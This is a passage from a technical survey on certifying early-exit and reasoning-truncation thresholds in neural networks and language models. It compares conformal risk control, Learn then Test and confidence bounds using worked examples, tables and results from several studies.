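The table gives the smallest calibration set each method needs to pass a threshold that has no losses, for δ = 5% and losses of 0 or 1. Conformal risk control doesn't use δ, and it needs smaller sets because its guarantee is weaker.

| Tolerance α | Conformal risk control | Exact binomial test | Simple Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 150 |
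| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 | 3,745 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |

The binomial column is close to 3/α. The Hoeffding column grows with 1/α², so halving α quadruples the number of inputs needed. At α = 5%, the binomial test needs 93 inputs to allow one loss, 124 to allow two and 153 to allow three.

Larger sets bring the methods closer together. At α = 5%, the numbers of permitted losses are:

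| Method | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 5 | 50 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 49 |
| Exact binomial test | 1 | 38 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0 | 35 |
| Simple Hoeffding bound | certifies nothing | 11 |

A threshold can pass at these counts, but a safe one may still fail. With 100 inputs, a threshold with a true risk of 2% passes the binomial test about 40% of the time. With 1,000 inputs, a threshold with a true risk of 4% has about the same chance of passing. A small calibration set therefore often forces the operator to run more computation than the tolerance requires, though it doesn't weaken the certificate.

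Bates and colleagues suggest collecting enough inputs to bring the upper bound within 10% of the true risk. In their simulations, this took around 1,000 inputs for risks near 10% and a few thousand for risks near 1%. Much rarer failures need far more inputs.

### Does each loss have to fall, or only the average?

Step 4 in the proof of conformal risk control requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any single input. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the same condition in their textbook, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Early exit can easily violate this condition. On a given input, a model may have the right answer at layer 8, switch to a wrong one at layer 16 and return to the right one by the last layer. As the threshold rises, the loss on that input goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0.

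Jazbec and colleagues acknowledge that real networks violate the condition. They argue that conformal risk control needs only a weaker one, that the average loss over all inputs doesn't increase from one layer to the next. The networks they tested generally satisfy this weaker condition, but their proof has two gaps.

One is in the step from layers to thresholds. The assumption concerns all inputs stopped at the same layer, but a threshold stops different inputs at different layers. Consider a network with exits after layers 1 and 2, followed by the full model:

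| Share of inputs | Confidence at layer 1 | Loss at layer 1 | Confidence at layer 2 | Loss at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 70% | any | 0 | any | 0 |

The average loss is 20% at layer 1, 10% at layer 2 and zero for the full model, so it falls with depth as the assumption requires. At a threshold of 0.7, the top group exits at layer 1 and the middle group at layer 2, and the risk is zero. A stricter threshold of 0.9 raises the risk to 10%, because the top group continues to layer 2, where its answers are wrong.

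The other gap would remain even if the risk did fall steadily as the threshold rose. The proof uses λ*, the threshold computed with the future input included, and equates the risk of λ* on fresh inputs with its expected loss on that future input. The two are equal for a threshold chosen independently of the future input. But λ* is the lowest threshold that performs well enough on a set containing that input, so its loss there tends to be lower than on a fresh input.

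A counterexample in *Conformal Risk Control* shows that this second gap matters. Each input has an independent loss at every threshold, equal to 1 with probability p, except at the highest threshold, where the loss is always 0. The average risk therefore never rises as the threshold increases. One can build this as an early-exit network by giving every input the same confidence at a given layer, so that each threshold selects a layer. The network then satisfies the assumption of Jazbec and colleagues. If n = 100, α = 5% and p = 8%, each unsafe threshold has a 9% chance of showing four or fewer losses, which is few enough to pass. With 20 unsafe thresholds, conformal risk control usually finds one that passes, and its expected risk is 6.8%. Moving p closer to 1 and adding enough thresholds brings the expected risk arbitrarily close to 100%.

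A falling average is therefore not enough for the exact guarantee. Two 2026 papers work out how much is lost without monotone losses. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that with m thresholds and independent inputs, the expected risk exceeds α by at most

B·√( ln(2m) / (2n) ) + B / ( 2·√( 2n·ln(2m) ) ),

provided the highest threshold is itself safe. They also prove that the growth rate, √(ln(m)/n), can't be improved for this selection rule. For 100 thresholds and 1,000 inputs, the possible excess is 5.6 points. An operator could aim for a lower target to compensate, but with a tolerance of 5% there is nothing left to aim for. With 10,000 inputs the excess is 1.8 points, which leaves a target of 3.2%.

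*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) traces the problem to stability, or how much the risk changes when one input enters or leaves the calibration set. If the selection rule is stable to within β, aiming for α − β restores the guarantee. For monotone losses, β = 0. The rule becomes unstable when the risk curve comes close to α in two distant places, because a single input can then move the threshold from one to the other. For smooth losses and a curve that crosses α steeply, the excess risk above α shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Early exit can't use that result directly, because losses of 0 or 1 jump as the threshold moves. With 101 thresholds and 1,000 inputs, the general result allows an excess of 7.5 points.

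These are worst cases, and the counterexamples are artificial. In the experiments of Jazbec and colleagues, the average test risk of conformal risk control stayed within the tolerance. Aldirawi and colleagues tested the method on object detection with a loss that can rise as well as fall, and the risk exceeded the target in about 48% of 3,000 random splits. The mean risk was still close to the target, and a guarantee about the average allows individual splits to exceed it. The method may well work on a real network whose answers fluctuate, but its operator would be relying on experience and could not call the result certified.

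*Conformal Risk Control* offers a simple fix, which is to replace each input's loss at λ with the highest loss that input has at λ or any higher threshold. The new loss can't rise with the threshold, so the original proof applies. In the network above, the top group would count as lost at 0.7 because it is lost at 0.9, and the calculated risk at 0.7 would be 10% instead of zero. The operator has already recorded all the exits, so the fix needs no new model runs. The more answers switch back and forth, the more the fix raises the calculated risk, which can force a higher threshold that saves less computation.

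### When to use Learn then Test

On a finite list of thresholds, the high-probability methods don't need the risk to fall as the threshold rises. Bates and colleagues state their theorem under that condition, and Jazbec and colleagues adopt it. But requiring the chosen threshold and every higher one to pass is the same as fixed-sequence testing from the top, which is valid without the condition. The upper-bound guarantee of Jazbec and colleagues therefore holds despite the gaps in their other proof.

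Jazbec and colleagues recommend upper confidence bounds over Learn then Test for early exit because the bounds saved more computation in their experiments. But their upper confidence bound version also used the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound and let improvements offset losses, while their Learn then Test version used Hoeffding–Bentkus and clipped improvements to zero. Learn then Test accepts any valid p-value, and checking whether an upper bound lies below α is a valid test, so an operator can use the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound in a fixed sequence too. The extra savings are a reason to choose that bound and to let improvements offset losses, but they are weak evidence for choosing one framework over the other.

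Learn then Test is the safer choice when answers change repeatedly with depth, when each layer has its own threshold, or when the candidates come from different families, because its guarantee doesn't depend on an assumption about the shape of the risk curve that the operator would have to check. However, it needs a larger margin than conformal risk control, permitting one loss in 100 instead of four. Jazbec and colleagues also rightly note that fixed-sequence testing saves much computation only if risk rises fairly steadily along the testing order, since an early bump in the curve ends the search.

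### Keeping the calibration inputs out of the design

All three methods assume that the operator fixed the candidate thresholds before seeing the calibration losses. The high-probability methods also assume that the operator had fixed the order of testing by then. An operator who tests the threshold with the lowest observed loss first may again select one that did well only by chance.

Dong and colleagues avoid this by fitting the stopping rule on a separate training pool and using 101 quantiles of its scores on that pool as candidate thresholds. The list and its order are therefore fixed before calibration begins. If the best order is unclear, Learn then Test can use a separate portion of the data to choose one, which leaves fewer inputs for the tests.

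The hardest rule to follow is not to reuse the calibration inputs after a failed attempt. Suppose no threshold passes, so the operator looks at the three lost questions, adjusts the confidence score until they no longer exit early, and tests again on the same 100 inputs. The number of lost questions may drop to zero while the true risk hardly changes, because the operator fitted the score to those three questions. Adding 50 inputs to the failed set and retesting is also a second attempt, and the original δ covers only one.

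An operator who expects to need several attempts can specify them all in advance and divide δ among them, as with families. Otherwise, each new attempt needs fresh inputs, at least 59 at α = 5% and usually many more. Methods that reweight old inputs or update the threshold during use are designed for changing traffic, and they don't make it valid to reuse a calibration set after a failed attempt.

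## Certifying exits at intermediate layers

Four studies from 2021 to 2024 contain most of the experiments on certified layer exits. The largest language model they stopped early had 770 million parameters, so the savings they measured are a poor guide to what a current model would save. Their methods for handling generated text, making several cuts at once and using small calibration sets still apply. Newer work covers larger models, but little of it concerns skipped layers.

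### Matching the final layer's answer

The simplest case is a model that reads an input and gives one answer, such as whether a movie review is positive. For Confident Adaptive Transformers, Schuster and colleagues took a 24-layer transformer already trained for such a task and added two small classifiers after each intermediate layer, leaving the original weights unchanged. One classifier gives that layer's answer, and the other estimates the probability that this answer matches the final layer's. The second classifier receives the layer's internal vector, the answers so far, the probability of the current answer and the difference between that probability and the next highest. Training it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the full model's answers are used to compute the target.

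A plain confidence score fits this loss less well because it estimates whether an answer is right. An early layer can be confidently right on an input that the full model gets wrong, and this loss counts that as a disagreement.

On any given input, the model must not exit at a layer that disagrees with the final one. Schuster and colleagues choose thresholds so that, with probability at least 1 − α, every disagreeing layer has a score at or below its threshold. The layers at or below their thresholds form a conservative set, which usually also includes some layers that agree with the final one. The model exits at the first layer outside this set.

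Two methods of choosing the thresholds were tested. The first calibrates each layer separately and divides α among the 23 intermediate layers. At α = 5% that leaves about 0.2% per layer, which forces the thresholds very high. The second uses a single threshold for all layers. For each calibration input where at least one layer disagrees with the final layer, it records the highest score among the disagreeing layers. For example, if four layers score 0.60, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.95, and the first and third disagree with the final layer, the recorded value is 0.70. The method then adds one infinite value to the recorded values as a safety margin and picks a threshold that at most a share α of them exceed.

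This is stricter than necessary. At a threshold of 0.65, the model would exit at the second layer, which agrees with the final one, but the method still counts the input as a failure because of the third layer. This strictness ensures that raising the threshold never adds a failure, so the average guarantee holds even if the model's answers switch back and forth between layers, a case that caused problems for conformal risk control.

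The table shows the results at α = 5%. The tasks are classifying the sentiment of movie reviews (IMDB), checking claims against Wikipedia (VitaminC), classifying news by topic (AG News) and rating how similar two sentences are (STS-B), where answers within 0.5 on a five-point scale count as equal.

| Task | Agreement with full model | Accuracy, full → truncated | Layers used of 24, shared threshold | Layers used of 24, separate thresholds |
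|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 97.2% | 94.0% → 92.7% | 10.8 | 15.7 |
| VitaminC | 96.9% | 90.6% → 89.0% | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| AG News | 97.1% | 94.4% → 92.5% | 10.2 | 20.6 |
| STS-B | 96.4% | not applicable | 17.6 | 23.6 |

Calibration saved computation as well as limiting risk. When Schuster and colleagues skipped calibration and let the model exit whenever the second classifier's score reached 0.95, agreement with the full model on IMDB was 99.98%, but the model used an average of 17.7 layers.

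Counting layers overstates the time saved. On the GPU used for testing, one layer took 0.85 milliseconds and the two classifiers added at each layer took 0.31. If these ran one after another, the early-exit model was faster than the full model on IMDB only if it exited before layer 17.6 on average. At α = 10%, it took 55% of the full model's time on IMDB but 98% on STS-B, even though it used an average of only 17.3 of the 24 layers on STS-B.

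### When one exit changes the rest of the text

When a model generates text, an early exit can affect later tokens in two ways. It may produce a different token, which the model then continues from. Even if the token is the same, later tokens use the vector that Schuster and colleagues copy up to the skipped layers in CALM, and this vector only approximates what those layers would have computed.

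The idealized rule from the first section, an oracle that exits as soon as a layer's prediction matches the final layer's, isolates the effect of copying. Its exits never change a token directly, so any divergence comes from the copied vectors. On news summaries, the oracle scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, while the full model scored 38.32. A harsher version that always gave later tokens the layer-1 vectors of earlier ones scored 38.31.

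Each layer's attention step multiplies the vectors of earlier tokens by its own matrices to produce "keys" and "values". CALM copies the vector, and each skipped layer applies its own matrices to it. This takes some arithmetic, but all the skipped layers can do it at the same time. When Schuster and colleagues copied the finished keys and values instead, the score fell to 23.02.

To study the effect of wrong tokens, researchers changed one token in a summary and let the full model write the rest. Early changes did more damage than late ones, since more text followed them. Substituting the full model's tenth choice did much more damage than substituting layer 1's top choice, because layer 1 is often right.

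This suggested being stricter at the start of a text. CALM's decaying threshold for the token at position t is

λₜ = 0.9λ + 0.1·e^(−τt/N), kept between 0 and 1,

where N is the maximum output length and τ sets how quickly the threshold falls. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, the threshold starts at 0.82, drops to about 0.73 halfway through and ends at 0.72. The range is small, but it gave the operator useful intermediate settings. With a constant threshold, the first attempt to save more computation on summaries lowered the similarity to the full model's text by more than 10 points. The operator still has only one number, λ, to certify.

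CALM treats each prompt as one calibration input. For a candidate λ, the operator generates the whole text with early exits, compares it with the full model's text and records a single loss between 0 and 1. The operator then applies Learn then Test to these losses to certify λ. Only the prompts have to be independent, so tokens within a text can depend on each other in any way, and certification doesn't require a theory of how errors spread from token to token.

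Testing exit thresholds on generated text requires a separate run for each threshold, because an exit at the fifth token, for example, changes the model's input at the sixth. For a classifier, one pass through all the layers is enough to show what every threshold would have done. CALM limits the number of runs by testing thresholds from high to low in steps of 0.05 and stopping at the first failure.

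The table gives the main results for an 8-layer T5 model at δ = 5%. Each cell shows the average number of layers used per token, the arithmetic per token relative to the full model (1.00 means equal) and the speedup of the whole system. The "gap" score is the difference between the two highest token probabilities, and the "classifier" score comes from a small network that predicts agreement with the final layer.

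| Loss and α | Score | News summaries | English–French translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual distance, 0.10 | gap | 5.73 / 2.27 / 1.41× | 3.35 / 1.52 / 2.01× | 1.65 / 0.32 / 1.63× |
| Textual distance, 0.10 | classifier | 7.16 / 0.97 / 1.42× | 5.50 / 0.94 / 2.05× | 2.59 / 0.42 / 1.10× |
| Textual distance, 0.25 | gap | 2.62 / 2.04 / 2.57× | 1.76 / 1.10 / 2.83× | 1.03 / 0.18 / 1.88× |
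| Textual distance, 0.25 | classifier | 4.51 / 0.87 / 2.04× | 2.97 / 0.82 / 2.00× | 1.37 / 0.20 / 1.11× |
| Increase in task error, 0.02 | gap | 3.75 / 2.13 / 1.96× | 3.19 / 1.49 / 2.10× | 1.65 / 0.32 / 1.63× |
| Increase in task error, 0.02 | classifier | 6.49 / 0.94 / 1.71× | 5.05 / 0.93 / 1.97× | 3.36 / 0.65 / 1.11× |
| Increase in task error, 0.05 | gap | 1.73 / 2.00 / 3.53× | 1.96 / 1.18 / 2.73× | 1.65 / 0.32 / 1.63× |
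| Increase in task error, 0.05 | classifier | 2.30 / 0.80 / 2.09× | 3.08 / 0.83 / 1.98× | 2.59 / 0.42 / 1.10× |

In every summary and translation setting, the gap score used fewer layers than the full model but up to 2.27 times as much arithmetic, because finding the two highest probabilities requires scoring all 32,128 vocabulary tokens after each layer visited. Generation was still faster, since the hardware can start on the next layer while it computes the score. An operator more concerned with energy use than speed might therefore prefer the classifier. In question answering, the answers average only five tokens, so reading the passage takes much of the time, and even 1.03 layers per token gives a speedup of just 1.88.

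Schuster and colleagues measured speed on one request at a time. A service that processes requests in batches may gain less, since a batch has to keep running until its last token exits.

The choice of confidence score made a large difference. On summaries, the oracle used about 1.5 layers without losing quality, while the certified gap thresholds used between 1.73 and 5.73. A third score, based on how little the vector changed between layers, saved almost no computation on summaries in three of the four settings. All of these thresholds carry the same guarantee, so the differences in computation come from how well each score identifies the tokens that are safe to exit on.

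### Several kinds of cut at once

Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, combined three cuts in BERT-base, a 12-layer text classifier:

- Token pruning drops input tokens whose estimated importance falls below a threshold.
- Layer exits stop the model when its answer probabilities are concentrated enough.
- Head pruning removes some of the 12 attention heads in each layer, which are parallel parts of the attention step. It removes the same heads for every input.

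They measured a layer's computation as the number of heads times the square of the number of tokens, because attention compares every token with every other. By this measure, halving the tokens and removing 3 of the 12 heads leaves 0.25 × 0.75, or 19%, of the computation. This somewhat overstates the savings from token pruning, since computation in the feedforward part of a layer grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. They also reported total arithmetic operations.

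The 18 settings for heads, 20 for tokens and 18 for exits give 6,480 combinations. The Bonferroni correction tests each at δ/6,480. For α = 5% and δ = 10%, the exact binomial test then needs at least 216 inputs without a loss, compared with 45 for one combination. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this penalty but requires ordering the combinations, and a three-dimensional grid has no obvious order from safest to riskiest.

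Pareto Testing uses part of the calibration data to decide which combinations of settings to test and in what order. The operator estimates the risk and computation of each combination on this part and discards any that another combination beats on both. For example, a combination that loses 2% of answers at 60% of the full model's computation eliminates one that loses 3% at 75%. A third that loses 4% at 40% stays in because it uses less computation. The operator then ranks the remaining combinations from strongest to weakest evidence of safety and tests them in that order on the rest of the data. The guarantee is valid because the order doesn't depend on the data used for the tests.

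The same procedure handles several risks, using the largest of their p-values for each combination. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues limited both the average loss and the loss within each class of correct answer. A limit on one class involves only some of the inputs, so they assign every input from another class a loss of exactly α. If a class makes up a share w of inputs and has risk r, the overall average is

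w·r + (1 − w)·α,

which is at most α exactly when r is at most α. The test can then use the whole calibration set. For a rare class, though, even a large r moves the average only slightly, so certifying it still takes many inputs.

Pareto Testing was evaluated on five text classification tasks at δ = 10%. Among the methods with a guarantee, it found the combinations that needed the least computation on every task and at every tolerance. On one task, the risk on fresh data exceeded α in more than 10% of random splits for two methods that did not correct for testing many combinations, while all the corrected methods stayed below 10%. With an added 15% cap on the loss in the worst class, the limit on the average loss determined the result at strict tolerances, and the worst-class cap determined it at loose ones.

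Evaluating 6,480 combinations takes a lot of computation, but a standard optimizer that tried only 50 gave reasonable results. An operator can also safely choose at random among the certified combinations for each request, because the resulting risk is a weighted average of risks that are all within the limit. At busy times, the operator could send more requests to combinations that use less computation, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the content of the request.

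### A hundred calibration inputs

CALM's experiments used about 8,000 calibration examples, while Jazbec and colleagues tried calibration sets of 100 and 1,000. They tested four early-exit image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of labeled photographs, with δ = 10% and 100 random splits of the data. The table shows the average reduction in layers across the four networks.

| Loss | Guarantee | α = 5%, n = 100 | α = 5%, n = 1,000 | α = 1%, n = 100 | α = 1%, n = 1,000 |
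|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy | average | 61% | 64% | 47% | 50% |
| Drop in accuracy | high probability | 46% | 60% | 0% | 38% |
| Disagreement | average | 51% | 52% | 34% | 39% |
| Disagreement | high probability | 38% | 50% | 0% | 31% |

At a 5% tolerance on accuracy, the high-probability guarantee reduced savings by 15 percentage points with 100 inputs but by only 4 with 1,000. At a 1% tolerance, 100 inputs were too few to certify any early exit with high probability.

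The average guarantee still allowed large savings at the 1% limit, but the evidence for them is weak. For disagreement, a threshold passes if none of the 100 answers changes, which would happen about one time in twenty even if the true disagreement rate were 3%. The average guarantee also depends here on the flawed proof from the previous section, although the measured risks stayed within the limit.

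Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of loss can matter. They fine-tuned a network with four exits to label every pixel in street scenes from a video game. It learned the task poorly, and its later exits were barely better than its first. With a 5% limit on the drop in quality, every image left at the first exit, saving 75%. With a 5% limit on disagreement, the saving was about 21%, because the early and late answers often differed even though they were about equally good.

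Jazbec and colleagues also repeated CALM's summary and question-answering experiments on the 770-million-parameter T5. Upper confidence bounds saved more computation than CALM's version of Learn then Test in every comparison, especially with 100 prompts. As the previous section noted, the two methods also treated improvements differently, and the savings shrank when Jazbec and colleagues set negative losses to zero.

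In their last experiment, Jazbec and colleagues applied the same methods to German–English translation with a draft model. The threshold sets how far the two models' token probabilities may differ before the system discards the draft from that point on. They calibrated it on 500 sentences, using the drop in translation quality as the loss. The measured risk stayed within the limit, and the methods ranked in the same order by speed as before.

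### Layer exits in current models

There is little published evidence on certified layer exits in current large language models. Wynn and colleagues certified exits in models with 32 layers, but they had to rule out exits in the first half of the network, so their system can skip at most half of the layers. Before layer 16, the models often assigned high confidence to wrong answers, and no confidence threshold allowed exits there while preserving performance.

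A certificate also can't save much computation if a model's predictions settle only near the last layer, even with a perfect confidence score and an unlimited calibration set. Wei and colleagues point out that recent models differ from earlier ones in architecture and training, which can change how predictions develop across layers. CALM's model was trained with a loss at every layer. Similar training might make more layers of a large model usable, but the results on small models can't show whether it would. Before collecting a calibration set, an operator can check the possible savings with little computation by running the full model on a few hundred inputs and finding the earliest layer that agrees with the last for each one. If even an oracle that exits at those layers saves little, calibration isn't worth the effort.

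Some newer methods drop the fixed threshold. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) argues that a fixed threshold accepts confident but wrong answers. Its method trains a second network to estimate how reliable the confidence score is, then multiplies the confidence by that estimate. An exit with a confidence of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.8 scores 0.72. During use, an algorithm keeps trying different thresholds and favors those that best balance this score against the number of layers used. The paper reports speedups of 1.70 to 2.10 times with a performance drop below 2%.

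They also prove a bound on risk, but it isn't a certificate in the sense used here. During use, the algorithm has no access to correct answers or the full model's answers, so it relies on the reliability network instead. If that network is overconfident on some kind of input, the algorithm will tend to choose thresholds that are too low and cannot detect the error. The algorithm also maximizes a trade-off between quality and computation instead of enforcing a limit α set by the user.

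### Pruned and compressed models

Permanently removing layers is statistically simpler than early exit. The operator tests a version with one layer removed, then two, and so on until one fails. Dutta and colleagues found that changed answers rose almost linearly as they removed layers from Llama 2 13B, which suggests that this order would work well. If no pruned version passes, however, every input goes to the full model, whereas an early-exit system can send only the hard ones there.

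Developers rarely run such tests when they release a compressed model. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model is equivalent to its original, most of them about quantization. None came with a preset limit on how large a difference would still count as equivalent, or with item-by-item outputs for the tasks behind the claim.

Singh also calculates how many test questions such a claim needs:

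n ≈ 6.18·p / m²,

where p is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, and m is the largest acceptable difference in accuracy. Across 1,707 comparisons the median p was 12%, so a margin of 2 points takes about 1,855 questions. A margin of 1 point takes four times as many. The difficulty of the test matters only through p. The general-knowledge benchmark MMLU needs 2,164 questions and the much harder GPQA only 749, because compression changed fewer results on GPQA.

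These counts give an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test, at a failure probability of 5%, when the two models are equally accurate. A one-sided test checks that accuracy falls by no more than m, which is all a certificate requires. Singh presents the counts as being for a two-sided test, which must also rule out a gain larger than m, but the chance of passing that test with these counts is closer to 60%. The formula uses a normal approximation, so it is suitable for planning a test, but certifying the result still requires the exact methods.

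The closest work to certified early exit at the scale of current models uses quantization. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, tested 11 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on accepting or rejecting a candidate finding or answer drawn from a patient's record. Their system keeps the decision of a 4-bit version if its margin between accepting and rejecting is above a certified threshold, and otherwise runs the full-precision model. The loss is disagreement between the two versions' decisions. Both versions run all their layers, but the threshold, calibration set and fallback work as they do for early exits.

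At α = 5% with one threshold per model, the system kept between 82% and 100% of the 4-bit decisions. But in one model, 17.4% of the rejections it kept differed from the full-precision decisions, so Lazem and Teahan switched to separate thresholds for accepting and rejecting. With separate thresholds, the models used on average 25.8% to 40.2% of the computation needed for full precision. These figures have no formal guarantee because Lazem and Teahan had used the calibration data to build the list of candidate thresholds. When they built the list from separate data, used one decision per patient and corrected for the number of options tested, the range became 26.7% to 48.4%. The formal guarantee required almost no extra computation for the most robust models and substantially more only for the fragile ones.

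With a single threshold, Llama 3.3 70B kept 82.2% of its 4-bit decisions, and Lazem and Teahan calculate its compute as 0.822 × 25% + 0.178 × 100%, or 38.4% of full precision. This leaves out the 4-bit runs on the decisions that go to full precision, which bring the total to 42.8%. Early exit avoids most of this extra compute because an input that fails the confidence check continues from the layer it has already reached.

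## Certifying shorter chains of thought

More can usually be cut from written reasoning than from the layers of a current model. Dong and colleagues cite a finding that, on mathematics benchmarks, the answer a model would give if interrupted typically stops changing after about 60% of its reasoning steps. That point is hard to recognize while the model is still reasoning, because nobody yet knows whether the answer will change again.

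### Asking for a provisional answer

To get a provisional answer, Dong and colleagues copy the question and the reasoning so far, then add the marker that closes the reasoning and the text "Final answer:". The model then generates its most probable token at each step, stopping at the first line break or after 48 tokens. If the system decides not to stop the reasoning, it discards the copy and the model resumes from the original, so the provisional answer doesn't affect what the model writes next.

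For the problem about two people's ages from the first section, where the right answer is 109, the provisional answers were:

| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

Each answer took four or five tokens. Full reasoning took 1,065 tokens including the final answer, and a fixed reasoning budget of 512 tokens would have taken 517. Requesting an answer at every checkpoint and stopping at 768 would have taken 796, because that total also includes six provisional answers.

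A common sign of a final answer is that it stops changing. Here, a rule that stops when two answers in a row agree would stop after 128 tokens with the wrong answer, 99. A rule that waits for three matching answers in a row would return 109, but only after 1,024 tokens, and the seven provisional answers would reduce its saving to eight or nine tokens.

### Stopping rules without a guarantee

Another sign that the model can stop reasoning is its confidence in a trial answer. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, prompt the model for a trial answer whenever it seems about to change its line of thought, and end the reasoning if the model is confident enough in that answer. Across 11 models and ten benchmarks, this shortened chains of thought by an average of 19.1% to 80.1% and improved accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0%. Accuracy can improve because models sometimes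 reach a right answer and then abandon it as they keep reasoning.

These averages don't show how often a given threshold will lose a right answer. In the experiments of *GLOBE* (2026), the share of answers passing a confidence test that were right fell from 78% to 45% beyond 800 tokens of reasoning, while the average confidence of trial answers stayed near 0.80, so the same threshold was much less reliable on long chains. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) notes that Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers. For this reason, Dynamic Early Exit also requires the model to end its reasoning on its own after the trial answer. On the MATH-500 benchmark, this second condition alone gave higher accuracy than confidence alone.

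Some rules use the model's internal vectors instead. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trains a small classifier on these vectors to estimate the probability that an intermediate answer is right. The model stops reasoning when the estimate reaches a threshold. But Wang and colleagues point out that the error rate at a given threshold varies with the signal, the model and the task.

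None of these rules comes with a guarantee, but an operator can add one by testing candidate thresholds on a calibration set.

### Certifying that the answer has settled

Wu and colleagues do this for a classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input. They divide the reasoning into steps at paragraph breaks, average the last-layer vectors of each step's tokens, and compress each average to 256 numbers. A linear classifier then estimates the probability that an answer given after that step would match the one given after full reasoning.

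In one of their examples, the model first reached the right answer, 63, at step 38 of 48, where the classifier's score was 0.72. The model then began double-checking, and the score fell to 0.48 by step 40. At step 41 the model arrived at 63 again and the score rose to 0.985. With a threshold of 0.9, the model would have stopped there and skipped the last seven steps.

The classifier predicts agreement with full reasoning, so training and calibrating it don't require correct answers. Wu and colleagues also tried a classifier that predicts whether the answer is right. That second classifier was overconfident, which they attribute to test questions that the model can't solve however long it reasons.

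The experiment used 1,000 difficult mathematics and science questions: 500 to train the classifier, 450 to calibrate the threshold and 50 to test the result. The rule removed up to 60% of the reasoning tokens without reducing accuracy. On three other benchmarks it removed up to 20%, and on one of those, MATH-500, it did no better than a fixed token budget.

Fifty test questions are too few to check a strict limit. A rule that changes 10% of answers overall would have about a one in nine chance of changing two or fewer of the 50. Wu and colleagues' formula for their test also uses one number for both α and δ, and they tried values from 5% to 50%. At a setting of 30%, the certificate would give only 70% confidence that at most 30% of answers change.

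The most drastic way to shorten a chain of thought is to skip it. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) certifies a rule for deciding when to do so. The system first answers without reasoning, then uses full reasoning only if an uncertainty score exceeds a threshold. An upper confidence bound on the loss in performance determines the threshold.

### Giving up on questions the model won't solve

A rule that waits for high confidence saves little on questions that are too hard for the model. Confidence may never reach the threshold, so the model reasons until its budget runs out. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second threshold, below which the system gives up without an answer. This threshold rises as the model reasons, so confidence has to keep improving. In a simple version, the confidence needed to continue is

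λ₊ / (1 + e^(−c(ω − B/2))),

where λ₊ is the confidence at which the system stops and answers, ω is the number of tokens generated so far, B is the full budget, and c sets how steeply the requirement rises. If λ₊ is 0.9, the model needs a confidence of 0.45 halfway through its budget. With a steep curve, it needs almost none at the start and nearly 0.9 at the end.

Each way of stopping has its own loss. When the system stops because confidence is high, the loss is 1 if the answer is wrong. Unlike lost-correct, this counts questions that full reasoning would also have got wrong. It doesn't count wrong answers on questions that run to the end, so α limits only the share of questions answered early and wrongly. The total error rate can be much higher.

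When the system gives up, the loss is the share of the current and remaining steps at which the provisional answer would have been right. If it gives up at step 6 of 10, and the answer would have been wrong at steps 6 and 7 but right at steps 8 to 10, the loss is 3/5. This measure gives little weight to questions that the model solves late. If the system gives up at the first of 20 steps on a question that the model would have solved only at the last step, the loss is 1/20. The system could give up on every such question and still meet a 5% limit. An operator who wants to limit how many solvable questions the system gives up on could use lost-correct and count giving up as a wrong answer.

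Wang and colleagues calibrate λ₊ first and then the threshold for giving up. They warn that the second step could break the first guarantee if the system gives up on proportionally more right answers than wrong ones. The warning applies to the error rate among answered questions, but the loss they define is an average over all questions. Giving up can only reduce the number of early answers that count toward this loss, so a certificate for it remains valid.

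The main test of the guarantee used Qwen3-8B on 1,011 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each of 40 random splits set aside 50 problems for calibration. Without a safety margin, the risk on the remaining problems often exceeded the limit, especially for giving up. With a Hoeffding margin, the risk stayed below the limit.

With 50 questions and δ = 5%, the margin is 17.3 percentage points, so the method can't certify any tolerance below that. For wrong early answers, where the loss is always 0 or 1, the exact binomial test could certify tolerances down to about 5.8% with the same 50 questions.

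In their experiments, Wang and colleagues also choose among several signals without dividing δ between them. With four signals (confidence, entropy, an internal-vector classifier and the number of tokens), the chance of selecting an unsafe rule could be up to four times δ. They acknowledge that testing many candidates calls for a correction. Dividing δ by four would widen the margin only from 17.3 to 20.9 points.

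The number of tokens saved by giving up depends on how many of the questions the model can solve. Wang and colleagues mixed questions that the model could solve with its full budget and ones it couldn't, in ratios of 3:1, 1:1 and 1:3. At 3:1, the confidence threshold produced most of the savings. At the other two ratios, the model's confidence never reached that threshold on many questions, and adding the second threshold saved tokens at similar accuracy.

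### A guarantee about the signal

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) presents a stopping rule that needs no calibration. Its preferred signal is stability, the number of consecutive steps that have given the same answer, capped at eight. The rule uses a betting test like the one behind the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound, but the gambler bets, as the model reasons, that stability will be above its own slow-moving average. At a 5% level, the system stops and answers once the stake has grown twentyfold. If stability has no tendency to exceed its average, the stake grows that much at most 5% of the time, however often the system checks.

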